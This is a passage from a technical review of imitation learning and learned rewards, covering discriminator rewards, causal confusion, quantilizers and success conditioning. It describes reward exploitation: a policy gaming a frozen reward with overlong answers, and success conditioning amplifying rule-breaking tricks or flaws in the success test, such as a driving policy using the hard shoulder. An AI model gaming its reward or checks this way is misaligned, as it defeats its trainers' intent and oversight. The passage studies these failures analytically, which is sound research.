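The simplest use of such a reward is reranking, which leaves the model unchanged. Wiliński and colleagues tested this on a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. They fitted a discriminator to its answers, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and picked the one the discriminator scored highest. A judge preferred this answer to a random alternative in 58.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner. The gain is modest given how well the discriminator separated the two sources, and the researchers suggest that the 16 candidates were too alike.

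Separation is measured by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the discriminator scores a random expert answer above a random policy answer. An AUC of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. In the reranking test the AUC was 0.875. It fell to 0.676 in a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions that made it an "expert" and one without. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from general differences between the two models' writing. A reward that favors answers for sounding like GPT-5.1 is overfitted even before any policy trains on it.

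They trained the policy using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. In one run, they fitted the discriminator once and froze it. In the other, they refitted it after every batch of answers, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's recent answers with matching demonstrations. Both runs started from a model already trained with SFT on the demonstrations.

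| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length at the start of training | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length at the end | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC at the last measurement | 0.076 | 0.54 |

The policy trained on the frozen reward ended up writing answers almost three times as long as the expert's, which averaged 532 tokens. An AUC of 0.076 means that the discriminator gave the expert's answer a higher reward than the policy's in fewer than 8 of every 100 random pairs.

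For adults, the frozen discriminator gave length a weight of +2.57 and squared length +2.75. As an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, those two terms alone multiply the discriminator's odds that it is a demonstration by about ten, although products of length with other features change the exact figure. Greater length had helped to identify demonstrations in the original data, but few answers there can have been as long as the ones the policy later wrote. The frozen reward set no limit on length, and the KL penalty was too weak to keep the policy's answers from growing.

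Refitting the discriminator removes the incentive to write longer answers. Once the policy starts writing them, they enter the data labelled as the policy's, and length no longer indicates that the expert wrote an answer. When the policy matches the demonstrations on the averages of all 44 inputs, the discriminator has no difference left to exploit. These averages are a richer version of Abbeel and Ng's feature totals.

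A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the pair counted as a tie, and the win rates exclude ties. The model trained with SFT alone had a win rate of 79.0%. The two columns below come from separate evaluation batches, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns.

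| Training | Win rate with all eight features | Win rate without length |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then frozen reward | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| SFT, then refitted reward | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Frozen reward, no SFT | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Refitted reward, no SFT | 72.1% | 84.6% |

After SFT, training on the frozen reward undid most of what SFT had gained, while training on the refitted reward added to it. When length is not among the reward's features, the two schedules hardly differ. Deleting this exploitable feature worked about as well as refitting here, but it also discards any legitimate preference about length, and a trainer has to know which feature to delete. The readable weights help identify it. Without SFT, the frozen run showed no comparable growth in length, so a frozen reward doesn't always fail this way.

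It is less clear that imitation explains the improvement. In the successful run after SFT, the measured distance between the policy's features and the expert's rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. A simpler baseline maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On Qwen after SFT it reached 73.8%, worse than SFT alone, which supports using the demonstrations to learn how much each score should count. On a Gemma model the order reversed, with the simple baseline reaching 75.9% and PARED 61.8%.

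The win rates come from a single language-model judge, which may favor certain styles and lengths. A model wrote all the demonstrations, and demonstrations from human experts, who are less consistent, could give different results. The published error margins don't include variation between training runs. The changes in length and AUC don't depend on the judge, so they are better evidence that the policy exploited the frozen reward.

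### Comparing one expert with another

Refitting the reward does little to reduce overfitting, because it keeps pulling the policy towards everything in the demonstrations, including accidental patterns. If the experts only drive at dusk, a policy that does the same would match them. A trainer needs further information to find out which patterns are accidental, and one source is disagreement between experts.

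Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, point out that IRL usually discards this information by pooling all recordings under the label "expert". Suppose nine drivers record at dusk and one at noon. The pooled average for dim light is 0.9, and a learner whose model allows all hours equally will give dim light a positive weight to match it. Checking each driver separately shows that this weight fits the nine dusk drivers noticeably badly and the noon driver not at all.

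Their remedy adds a penalty to the fit:

penalty = λ × sum over experts of ‖expert's average features − averages expected under the current reward‖².

If the learner matches the pooled average of 0.9, each of the nine dusk drivers contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the noon driver contributes (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, for a total of 0.90 before multiplying by λ. Lane-keeping adds nothing if all ten drivers do it equally well. The penalty pushes the neural network that produces the features towards ones that give every expert the same best-fitting reward, and dropping the dim-light feature removes the whole 0.90.

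They tested the method on simulated robots. They learned a reward with AIRL, then changed the robots' body mass and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The table gives the average true return, along with the result for an ordinary smoothness penalty, which stops the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
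|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The improvement over no penalty is large, but smoothness alone accounts for most or all of it on the walker, hopper and half-cheetah. For these robots, having some restraint on the reward may matter more than comparing experts. The researchers also created the variety among the experts artificially, by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies.

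The method requires recordings sorted by expert, and the best λ varies from task to task. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose λ by performance on the true reward, which a trainer who needs IRL doesn't have. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set λ. The penalty also has no effect on habits that all the experts share. If the tenth driver had recorded at dusk too, the method would not have penalized a reward that depended on dim light.

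### Modelling each demonstrator's errors

The invariance penalty treats every expert as competent. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for demonstrators who are wrong about what matters or careless in pursuing it. Demonstrator i acts on the reward

rᵢ = r + εᵢ,

where r is the true reward and εᵢ is a personal bias, and picks better actions more reliably the higher a precision βᵢ is. The learner estimates r and everyone's ε and β together. Each bias adjusts until the model reproduces that person's own behaviour, and the shared reward follows an average in which precise demonstrators count for more.

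Plain IRL has no such way to account for demonstrators' errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if it treats equal amounts of data from several imperfect people as if they all came from one expert, the resulting policy earns the average of those people's returns. In a gridworld with three rewarding corners, their simulated demonstrators visited one corner too often, and plain IRL overvalued that corner. The new method removed this bias from the reward. It performed 30.3% better than plain IRL, averaged over 121 combinations of bias and carelessness.

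On a simulated lunar lander with biased, careless demonstrators, the method earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 times for the IRL algorithm it builds on. The two performed about equally on clean data. In a harder test, the learner trained on one run each from a good, a mediocre and a very poor policy for a hopping robot. Modelling the demonstrators' errors helped, but the learner still did worse than when it trained on the good run alone.

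Each demonstrator adds another bias to learn, in practice a whole neural network, and the solution is not unique. The model could fit everyone's behaviour perfectly with r = 0 by putting all their aims into the biases. A penalty on large biases discourages this, and so determines what counts as an error. Suppose the true weight on tailgating is −0.5 and three equally precise drivers act as if it were −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2. Minimising the squared biases sets the shared weight to the drivers' average, −0.5, which is correct. If all three underrate the danger and act on −0.4, −0.2 and 0, the same rule gives −0.2. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because behaviour alone doesn't separate aims from mistakes. This method separates them by assuming that people's mistakes differ and roughly cancel out.

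### Training against every reward that fits

A learner can also avoid committing to one reward. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a set of candidates, made up of every reward under which the best policy beats the expert by no more than a chosen amount. They then look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. A policy's regret under a reward is how far its return falls below the best possible return, and the learner solves

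min over policies, max over candidate rewards, of regret(policy, reward).

Suppose two rewards fit the dusk recordings, and the car can now choose when to leave.

| | Leave now | Wait for dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Return if only driving and delay matter | 10 | 8 |
| Return if dim light also matters | 10 | 10.5 |
| Largest regret | 0.5 | 2 |

A learner that had settled on the second reward would wait. If it must pick one of these two plans for every trip, the minimax rule picks leaving now, because that plan's regret is never more than 0.5. But the rule guards against the largest possible regret, even if the candidate reward that produces it is wrong. If the bonus for dim light were 5 instead of 2.5, waiting would return 13 under the second reward and leaving now would have a regret of 3, so the rule would have the car wait for dusk.

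In practice, the algorithm trains two policies and a reward in turn. It trains the first policy to maximize the current reward, which gives an estimate of the best possible return. The second is the policy the trainer will keep. The algorithm then updates the reward to widen the gap between the two policies' returns, with a penalty if the reward leaves the candidate set.

Zhou and Li tested this in mazes where the learner sees only a small area ahead. With ten demonstrations, or even one, their method learned with less practice than the standard methods needed. With ten demonstrations from one maze, it also outperformed GAIL and two other methods at learning to reach the goal in three mazes with different layouts. The advantage was smaller on robot tasks with fixed data. Adding the method to an existing algorithm raised one robot's score from 113 to 121 and left another's at 108.

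The method requires training a second policy and setting a threshold for the candidate set, which the trainer has to adjust by trial. A threshold that is too strict may exclude every reward that matches the task, while with one that is too loose, no policy does well under all the candidates. The guarantees require that the set contain a suitable reward and that some policy have low regret under every reward in it. Zhou and Li expect these conditions to hold more often for tasks with a clear success or failure, such as reaching an exit.

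### Stopping at good enough

All these methods still end by maximising something, though demonstrators often don't. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described people as *satisficing*, meaning they look for an acceptable option and then stop. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues turn this idea into a training objective in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025).

The trainer lists features for which less is better, such as a lunar lander's distance from its landing pad and its speed of rotation. If the learner's run is no worse than a demonstration on every feature, it costs no more under any non-negative weights, so the demonstrator should accept it without anyone knowing the weights. The learner minimises its distance from this condition, called *subdominance*:

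sum over features of max(0, α × (learner's value − demonstration's value) + 1).

α sets a safety margin of 1/α. With α = 5, suppose the demonstration lands 0.4 from the pad with a rotation of 0.5, and the learner manages 0.1 and 0.6. The distance term is 5 × (0.1 − 0.4) + 1 = −0.5, which counts as zero, and the rotation term is 5 × (0.6 − 0.5) + 1 = 1.5. Landing even closer to the pad would gain the learner nothing, so it can improve only by rotating less. An ordinary weighted reward would let it offset its rotation by landing ever closer to the pad.

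Syed and Schapire's game also required the trainer to know the sign of each feature, but it guaranteed only that the learner would beat the demonstrators' average. This method compares the learner with each demonstration separately, and demonstrations that the learner already beats by a wide enough margin stop influencing it. The learner can therefore ignore poor demonstrations without a model of the demonstrators' errors.

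In a task where a cart balances a pole, T-REX, which infers a reward from ranked demonstrations and then maximises it, kept the pole up almost perfectly, with a return of 199 out of 200. But its cart moved from side to side much more than in the demonstrations. Its runs did at least as well as a demonstration on every feature only 0.04 times as often as another randomly chosen demonstration did. The satisficing learner had a return of 198 and a ratio of 2.64. Its ratio was above 1 on all five tasks, though GAIL's was higher on two of them and zero on two others. When the demonstrations were recordings of non-experts playing the lunar lander game, the satisficing learner averaged 193, compared with 173 for the players and −75 for the best of the existing methods.

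Giving up maximisation can lower performance. On a hopping robot, a version of T-REX that used the same features scored 2,657, compared with 1,470 for the satisficing learner. The guarantee also covers only the listed features. Shah and colleagues tried having the learner infer its own features from judgements about which demonstrations were acceptable. On the lunar lander, that version met the demonstrators' standards on the original features 2.24 times as often as a random demonstration did, yet its average true return was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. The standards on those features didn't capture what the true reward was penalising.

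### Cloned policies latch onto wrong cues too

Cloned policies make largely the same mistakes as learned rewards, so overfitting gives little reason to prefer either method. The clone that brakes when the dashboard light is on has fitted an incidental feature of its recordings, just as the grid network did. De Haan and colleagues trace this error, usually called *causal confusion*, to a training procedure that ignores cause and effect.

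*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the distinction in symbols. In the recordings,

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1,

because the light comes on only when the driver brakes. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake).

The "do" marks an intervention. Behaviour cloning fits the first probability, but a good driver needs to know the second. More recordings only make the estimate of the first more precise.

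De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy that can run with any chosen subset of its inputs, then intervene to find the right subset, either by letting the policy act in the environment or by questioning the expert. The number of subsets doubles with every input, so 30 inputs give about a billion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that their tests used simplified environments in which the experimenters had planted the misleading cue themselves. The 2020 paper tackles a single common case, in which a policy sees recent history and learns to repeat its last action. Knowing the misleading cue in advance makes the problem much easier, and the paper's method needs no practice in the environment.

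The problem persists in current robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. So far, each case has needed either its own fix or the general but labor-intensive one of asking the expert during training, as DAgger does. Rewards learned from people's comparisons share the weakness, and *Causal Machine Learning* adds that input chosen to teach reduced the data needed but did not remove the weakness.

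The two kinds of learner act differently on a wrong cue. Michaud and colleagues imagine a reward learner that misreads the dashboard light and gives positive reward to braking while it is on. This gives the car an incentive to switch the light on, by pressing the brake, and to keep it on. The reward learner could therefore brake on an empty road, whereas the clone's mistake is that it doesn't respond when a pedestrian steps out.

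## Imitation conditioned on success, a goal or a return

In conditioned imitation, the trainer labels each run with its outcome, as with the drives marked "crashed" or "arrived safely". The policy learns to predict actions from the state and the label, and the user then gives it the label for the outcome they want.

The label can be a return. If the user asks for 90 points, the policy acts as the demonstrators did on runs that scored 90. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, names upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) as an early example and credits the Decision Transformer (2021) with popularizing the idea. The Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the requested return and the run so far.

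The label can also be a goal, such as a place to reach. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) explains goal-conditioned supervised learning with the example of a space robot that sets out for point B but ends up at point C. The method relabels the run as a demonstration of how to reach C. Every run then counts as a success at reaching the place where it ended, and nobody has to write a reward function.

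The simplest label has two values, success and failure. A user who will only ever ask for success can drop the failed runs and the label, and clone what remains. Many developers of language models do this when they sample several answers to each question, keep those that pass a test and fine-tune the model on them. (A label can also name an unwanted trait, which the user then leaves out.)

### Reweighting actions by their success

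Let π₀ be the policy that produced the runs. Let V(s) be the chance that it succeeds from state s, and Q(s, a) the chance that it succeeds if it takes action a there first. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a on successful runs is

π₊(a|s) = P(a|s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Success conditioning multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate. Suppose a driver uses the motorway and the back road equally often, and arrives on time on 90% of motorway trips and 60% of back-road trips. The average is 75%, so the motorway's share rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.75 = 60%. With the new policy, the driver arrives on time on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% of trips.

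Conditioning on success does not change the probability of a habit that has no effect on success. If trips at dusk succeed as often as other trips, the new policy sets out at dusk as often as the old one did, whereas a policy trained on a reward for dim light would seek out dusk more often. If the roads are emptier at dusk, conditioning on success raises the share of dusk trips in proportion to how much the empty roads help.

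Russo proved that π₊ is the exact solution to a trust-region problem. Such a problem asks for the largest improvement available within a set distance of the old policy, because estimates based on the old policy's runs become less reliable further away. Here the distance at each state is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ² = sum over actions of (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s))² / π₀(a|s),

and states count according to how often successful runs visit them. The improvement is a first-order estimate, which ignores the fact that a new policy visits different states. In most trust-region methods the trainer sets the permitted distance. In this one the data set it, through a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*: the variance of Q across the old policy's actions, divided by V². At every state,

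relative gain from choosing the next action with π₊ = χ² distance moved = action-influence.

For the driver, the relative increase in success rate, the distance and the influence all equal 0.04. The success rate rises from 0.75 to 0.78, the distance is 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5, and the influence is 0.15²/0.75².

The proof starts from the formula for π₊, which makes π₊/π₀ − 1 equal to (Q − V)/V for every action. Squaring both sides and averaging over the old policy's actions gives the χ² distance on the left and the action-influence on the right. For any policy π, the relative gain is the average of (π/π₀ − 1) times (Q − V)/V over the same actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is largest for a given χ² distance when π/π₀ − 1 is proportional to (Q − V)/V, as it is for π₊.

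Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate from any state, but it may barely raise it. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505, which the old policy takes equally often. The two actions make up 49.5% and 50.5% of successful runs, so conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always taking the better action would give 0.505, so success conditioning closes 1% of the gap.

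A trainer can anticipate this failure by measuring the distance between the original and conditioned policies, because a policy that has hardly moved has hardly improved. The calculation needs only the two policies' probabilities on the successful runs already collected. However, the equality holds for exact conditioning. A network that has memorised a few lucky runs will also have moved a long way, and in that case the distance is not evidence of improvement.

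### How much likelier a behaviour can become

The same rule limits how far conditioning can spread a behaviour. Let p be the old policy's success rate and E any event in a run, such as running a red light. Then

P(E | success) = P(E and success) / p ≤ P(E) / p.

Imitating only successful runs can multiply a behavior's frequency by at most one over the success rate. If 20% of runs succeed, a behavior that occurred in one run in 10,000 occurs in at most one successful run in 2,000, and a behavior that never occurred still never occurs. This limit is loose when success is rare. If one run in 1,000 succeeds, a trick that appeared in one run in 1,000 could account for every success, and the new policy would then use it every time. This is a concern if the trick exploits a flaw in the test of success.

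This bound describes the successful runs in the data. Whether it also describes what the new policy does depends on the environment. From a given starting state, the probability of a whole run, given success, is a product with two factors for each step:

P(action | state, success) × P(next state | state, action, success).

The new policy supplies the first factor. If every action has only one possible result, the second factor is always 1, so running the policy reproduces the successful runs in the right proportions and the bound still holds. This is true of a language model writing an answer, since the next state is the current text plus one word. The bound then applies to each prompt separately, with p as the success rate on that prompt.

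When outcomes depend partly on chance, successful runs also had better luck than average, which the new policy can't reproduce. For example, suppose a driver meets a traffic jam on half of all days and always arrives on time when there is no jam. In a jam, the driver can arrive on time only by driving illegally on the hard shoulder, and does so in 1% of jams.

| | Days with driving on the hard shoulder |
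|---|---|
| Old policy, all days | 0.5% |
| Old policy, days when it arrived on time | 0.99% |
| New policy, all days | 50% |

The old policy succeeds on 50.5% of days, so the bound allows hard-shoulder driving to become about twice as common. It is about twice as common on the successful days in the data as on all days, but most of those successful days had no jam, and the new policy still meets a jam on half of its days. The new policy copies what successful drivers did in a jam, and all of them used the hard shoulder, so hard-shoulder driving becomes 100 times as common. The car is now always on time, which is a perfect result by the trainer's measure.

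A language model that calls outside tools or talks to people is in the same position as the driver, because the replies it gets depend partly on chance. Averaging over many prompts has a similar effect even without tools, because the model still has to answer the prompts it used to fail on.

Jams also weaken the guarantee on how well the trained policy performs. Russo shows that if a trained policy's total prediction loss over a run exceeds the best possible by Δ, its success rate is within √(MΔ/2) of the exact success-conditioned policy's. M is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the exact policy visits a state to how often the successful runs did. With a fixed start and no randomness in the environment, M is 1, and a Δ of 0.02 allows an error of 0.1 in the success rate. In the example, M is about 50, because jams fill half of the exact policy's days and under 1% of the successful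 ones. The same Δ then allows an error of about 0.7, so the bound guarantees very little.

Within a single decision, the χ² distance limits increases in the probability of rare actions more tightly than the KL penalty that developers usually apply to language models. For an action with old probability δ, Russo shows that a fixed χ² budget allows a new probability of order √δ, whereas a fixed KL budget allows one of order 1/log(1/δ). If the budget is 1 and the old policy takes an action one time in a million, the new policy can take it at most about 0.1% of the time under χ² and about 9.5% under KL.

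### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier proposed the *quantilizer*, a design with a deliberate cap of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an answer to maximisers whose goal leaves something out, such as a system told to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people take. It ranks them by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people take them. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks it approaches the highest-scoring action that anyone takes. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm that the score doesn't measure rises by at most a factor of 1/q. If ordinary trades do £1 of such harm on average, a quantilizer with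 q = 0.1 does at most £10 per trade on average. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives Taylor's proof that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score possible under a given cap on how much likelier any action may become.

Imitating the best-scoring tenth of recorded runs is equivalent to quantilizing over whole runs with q = 0.1, if chance has no effect after the start. But a quantilizer's designer chooses the cap, while in success conditioning the cap depends on how often the old policy succeeded. Success conditioning also often raises the probability of better actions by much less than its cap allows. In the example with two nearly equal actions, p is 0.5, so the better action's probability could double from 0.5 to 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes the better action every time because it has a score that ranks the two actions correctly, which the success-conditioned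 learner never estimates. Its success rate is 0.505, compared with 0.50005 for success conditioning.

How well both caps protect against harm depends on the behaviour they start from. If people often do the harmful thing, limiting it to at most ten times its original likelihood gives no protection.

### Repeating the procedure

A trainer can run the new policy, keep its successes and condition on success again. Russo left open what happens when this process is repeated. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of tasks, it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took.

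Convergence can be slow. In the two-action example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.505/0.495 ≈ 1.02, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. For tasks with a single decision, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows with log(1/ε). For longer tasks with discounting, their bound grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. They suggest the slowness is partly an advantage because the policy never changes abruptly.

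Repetition also loosens the cap on new behaviour. The caps from each round multiply, so ten rounds with a success rate near one half allow a behaviour to become about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the only remaining restriction is that actions with zero probability stay at zero. This excludes almost nothing for a language model, which normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. A trainer who relies on success conditioning to keep a policy close to its demonstrations therefore has to keep track of the number of rounds.

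In practice the policy may also get stuck. The proof assumes exact updates, but a trainer has only a finite sample, which may not include a good but rare action. Russo points out that nothing in the method forces the policy to try such actions again.

### High returns that depend on luck

Success conditioning improves whatever counts as success, which may differ from what the trainer cares about. The difference is easy to miss when the label is a return. For example, one action might always return 1, while another returns 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5. If the recordings contain both equally often and the user asks for a return of 10, the policy always takes the second action, because only that action ever returned 10, and the user gets on average half of what the first action would have returned.

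Russo describes a labelling method that avoids the problem. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each run as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. A run with a return of 1 out of a possible 10 therefore has a 10% chance of being marked a success. This makes the success rate proportional to the average return, so the guarantee of improvement also applies to the return.

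| Runs that the policy imitates | Share of the safe action | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50% | 0.75 |
| Runs labelled in proportion to payout | 67% | 0.83 |
| Runs that paid at least 1 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Runs that paid 10 | 0% | 0.50 |

A simple threshold of 1 does better here than the labelling with the guarantee, because it separates the two actions more sharply. Russo gives an exact formula for the trade-off at a single decision:

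gain with the threshold / gain with proportional labels = √(ratio of their action-influences) × correlation.

The correlation is between the actions' average payouts and their chances of passing the threshold. For a payout of 10 it is −1, since only the action with the lower average passes. When the threshold ranks the actions wrongly like this, a larger action-influence makes the loss larger. Here the action-influence is nine times as large as with proportional labels, so the change is √9 × (−1) = −3 times the gain of 0.083 from those labels, a loss of 0.25.

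In a larger example with 100 actions, one action reliably gives a return of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5, with returns clustered near 0 and 1. Moderately high thresholds picked out the reliable action and beat proportional labelling. Very high thresholds favoured the most erratic of the other actions, and the resulting policy was worse than the initial one.

A policy that gambles in this way has acquired a preference the task did not require. The demonstrators may have taken the second action without any preference for risk, and the preference for gambling appeared only when the user asked for a return that only gambling could produce. Similarly, asking a driving policy for a record journey time would select the drives in which someone ran red lights without consequence.

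### One policy for many goals

A policy that serves several goals can also get worse even when neither luck nor a badly chosen label is involved. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) divide goal conditioning into two steps. The first pools the runs, which mixes the actions the policy took for every goal. The second raises the probability of the actions that led to the requested goal. The second step always improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by a larger amount.

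For example, turning left at a junction might lead home 60% of the time and to the shop 40% of the time, while turning right does the reverse. The current policy turns left 90% of the time when asked for home and right 90% of the time when asked for the shop, so it reaches the requested place on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of trips. The trainer asks for each place equally often, pools the trips and relabels each with the place it reached. Half of the pooled trips went left, and 60% of the trips that ended at home had gone left. A new policy trained to imitate the relabelled trips therefore turns left only 60% of the time when asked for home, and gets there on 52% of trips, down from 58%.

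The pool no longer records the car's goal on each trip, the information that made the old policy good. In Eysenbach and colleagues' example, returns fall by about 13%. They prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse in every round, and that neither more data nor a larger network solves the problem. Pooling does no harm if the goals take the policy through different states, and can help if the goals call for similar actions.

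With a single goal, there is no averaging, and conditioning on the goal improves the policy, as Russo's result implies. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose a correction that cancels the averaging step, and they prove that the correction improves the policy under some assumptions.

Relabelling can also entrench habits. Zhang and colleagues observe that if their space robot wanders at first, relabelling turns those runs into perfect demonstrations of how to reach the places where they ended. The robot copies them, wanders again and collects more, and the relabelled data don't include the goal it was originally given. Their remedy scores each run a second time against that original goal, using a learned estimate of how close the final state came to it. In their tests, this version overcame the early biases and matched or beat the leading relabelling methods.

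### When a policy takes its own action as evidence

Everything so far assumes that the learner sees what the demonstrator saw. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when it doesn't. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert, which don't show where the prize is until a box is opened, learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

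Now the model has to choose. It opens box 1 at random and then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opened box 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

As in the dashboard light example, "do" marks an intervention. The model uses the first probability where it should use the second, so it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They imagine a restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

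Asking for success can make things worse, because the request also acts as false evidence about conditions the recordings leave out. For example, suppose expert drivers hear traffic reports that aren't recorded. On half of all mornings the motorway is clear, and they take it and always arrive on time. On the other mornings they take the back road, which is on time 80% of the time regardless of motorway traffic. Because every recorded motorway trip is on time, conditioning on punctuality raises the motorway's share of trips from 50% to 0.5 × 1/0.9 ≈ 56%.

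But the learner has no radio, and half of its motorway trips run into trouble. A plain clone would be on time on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of mornings. A clone conditioned on being on time manages about 63%, because the conditioning amounts to assuming that the motorway is clear. This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, which requires the learner's state to include everything that influenced the old policy's choices. A language model trained on its own successful answers meets that requirement, since it wrote them using only the text it could see, but a model trained on people's answers may not.

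The problem disappears if the learner's observations reveal the hidden fact, for example because it can see the queue from the slip road. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues recommend treating past actions as interventions. The learner randomly guesses the hidden fact according to its current beliefs and acts as an expert would if the guess were right. It then updates its beliefs only on what happens next. Under broad conditions the learner's behaviour converges to the expert's, but the designer must know which hidden facts influenced the expert's choices.

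### Learning from the failures too

Success conditioning throws away the failed runs, or at least never asks for them. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, study what a trainer gains by adding a second term to the training loss, which compares a successful action a₊ with a failed one a₋:

max(0, δ + ln π(a₋|s) − ln π(a₊|s)).

The term is zero once the policy prefers the successful action by a margin of δ. A second version measures this preference relative to the old policy's preference.

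For tasks with one decision, both versions provably do at least as well as success conditioning when the margin and the weight on the successful runs are large enough. They do strictly better unless all the actions that ever succeed are equally good. In the example with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, success conditioning multiplies the odds of the better action by only 1.02. The second version's comparison term, used alone with a margin of 1, multiplies them by e ≈ 2.7, which raises the better action's share to 73% and the success rate to 0.5023.

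A small margin is counterproductive. Because success depends partly on luck, some pairs show the better action failing and the worse one succeeding. Once the policy reaches the margin, pairs that favour the better action have no further effect, but the misleading pairs keep pushing the policy toward the worse one. With two actions, the second version does worse than success conditioning whenever the margin δ is below the logarithm of the ratio of their success rates.

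Two limits matter for language models. First, if each complete answer either always passes the test or always fails it, as with a checker for mathematical answers, the comparison adds nothing, so both methods arrive at the same policy. Second, in tasks with several decisions, Sarangi and Sinha construct a case in which success conditioning performs better for every margin and every finite weight. The 1/p bound also doesn't automatically apply to the new policy, because that policy no longer reproduces a conditional probability.

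They also tested the methods on a model that retrieves passages for search queries, with another language model scoring the results. Starting from an early checkpoint, training on successes raised the average score of sampled outputs from 0.530 to 0.647, and adding the second version's comparison raised it to 0.684. For the outputs that the model ranked highest, which matter more in a search engine, training on successes lowered the score from 0.394 to 0.386, and the combined method raised it to 0.470.

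Simply labelling the failures has worked less well on robots. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a hidden trap that makes the obvious approach fail. In one, the arm has to put a cube into a box covered by a nearly invisible lid. They recorded language-model agents attempting the tasks and used the recordings to fine-tune two robot-control models, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM. They trained one version of each model on successful runs only. They trained the other on both successes and failures, with "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" added to the instruction, and gave it the success label at test time. The table shows how many of 31 new task instances each version solved within three attempts.

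| Model | Successes only | Successes and labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 | 3 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 |

The labelled versions also solved fewer of the 62 instances that the training data came from. The counts are small, but the labelled versions did worse in all six comparisons.

Bayes' rule gives little reason to expect a gain here. A policy that has learned the labels perfectly and is asked for success acts according to P(action | state, success), as a perfect clone of the successful runs would. Labelled failures can help only indirectly, for instance by teaching the network how objects move. In this test, adding them also left fewer successful examples to train on, because Xie and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed. They say that their results do not isolate the cause of the drop.

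Both versions may have done worse because the recorded agents had information that the robot models lacked. Many of the recordings show an agent's second or third attempt, when it remembered what had gone wrong before. An agent that had already left a cube on top of the invisible lid might begin its next attempt by pushing the lid aside. The robot models had no memory of earlier attempts, so nothing in their input explained the push.

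## Naming an unwanted trait during training so that it is not learned

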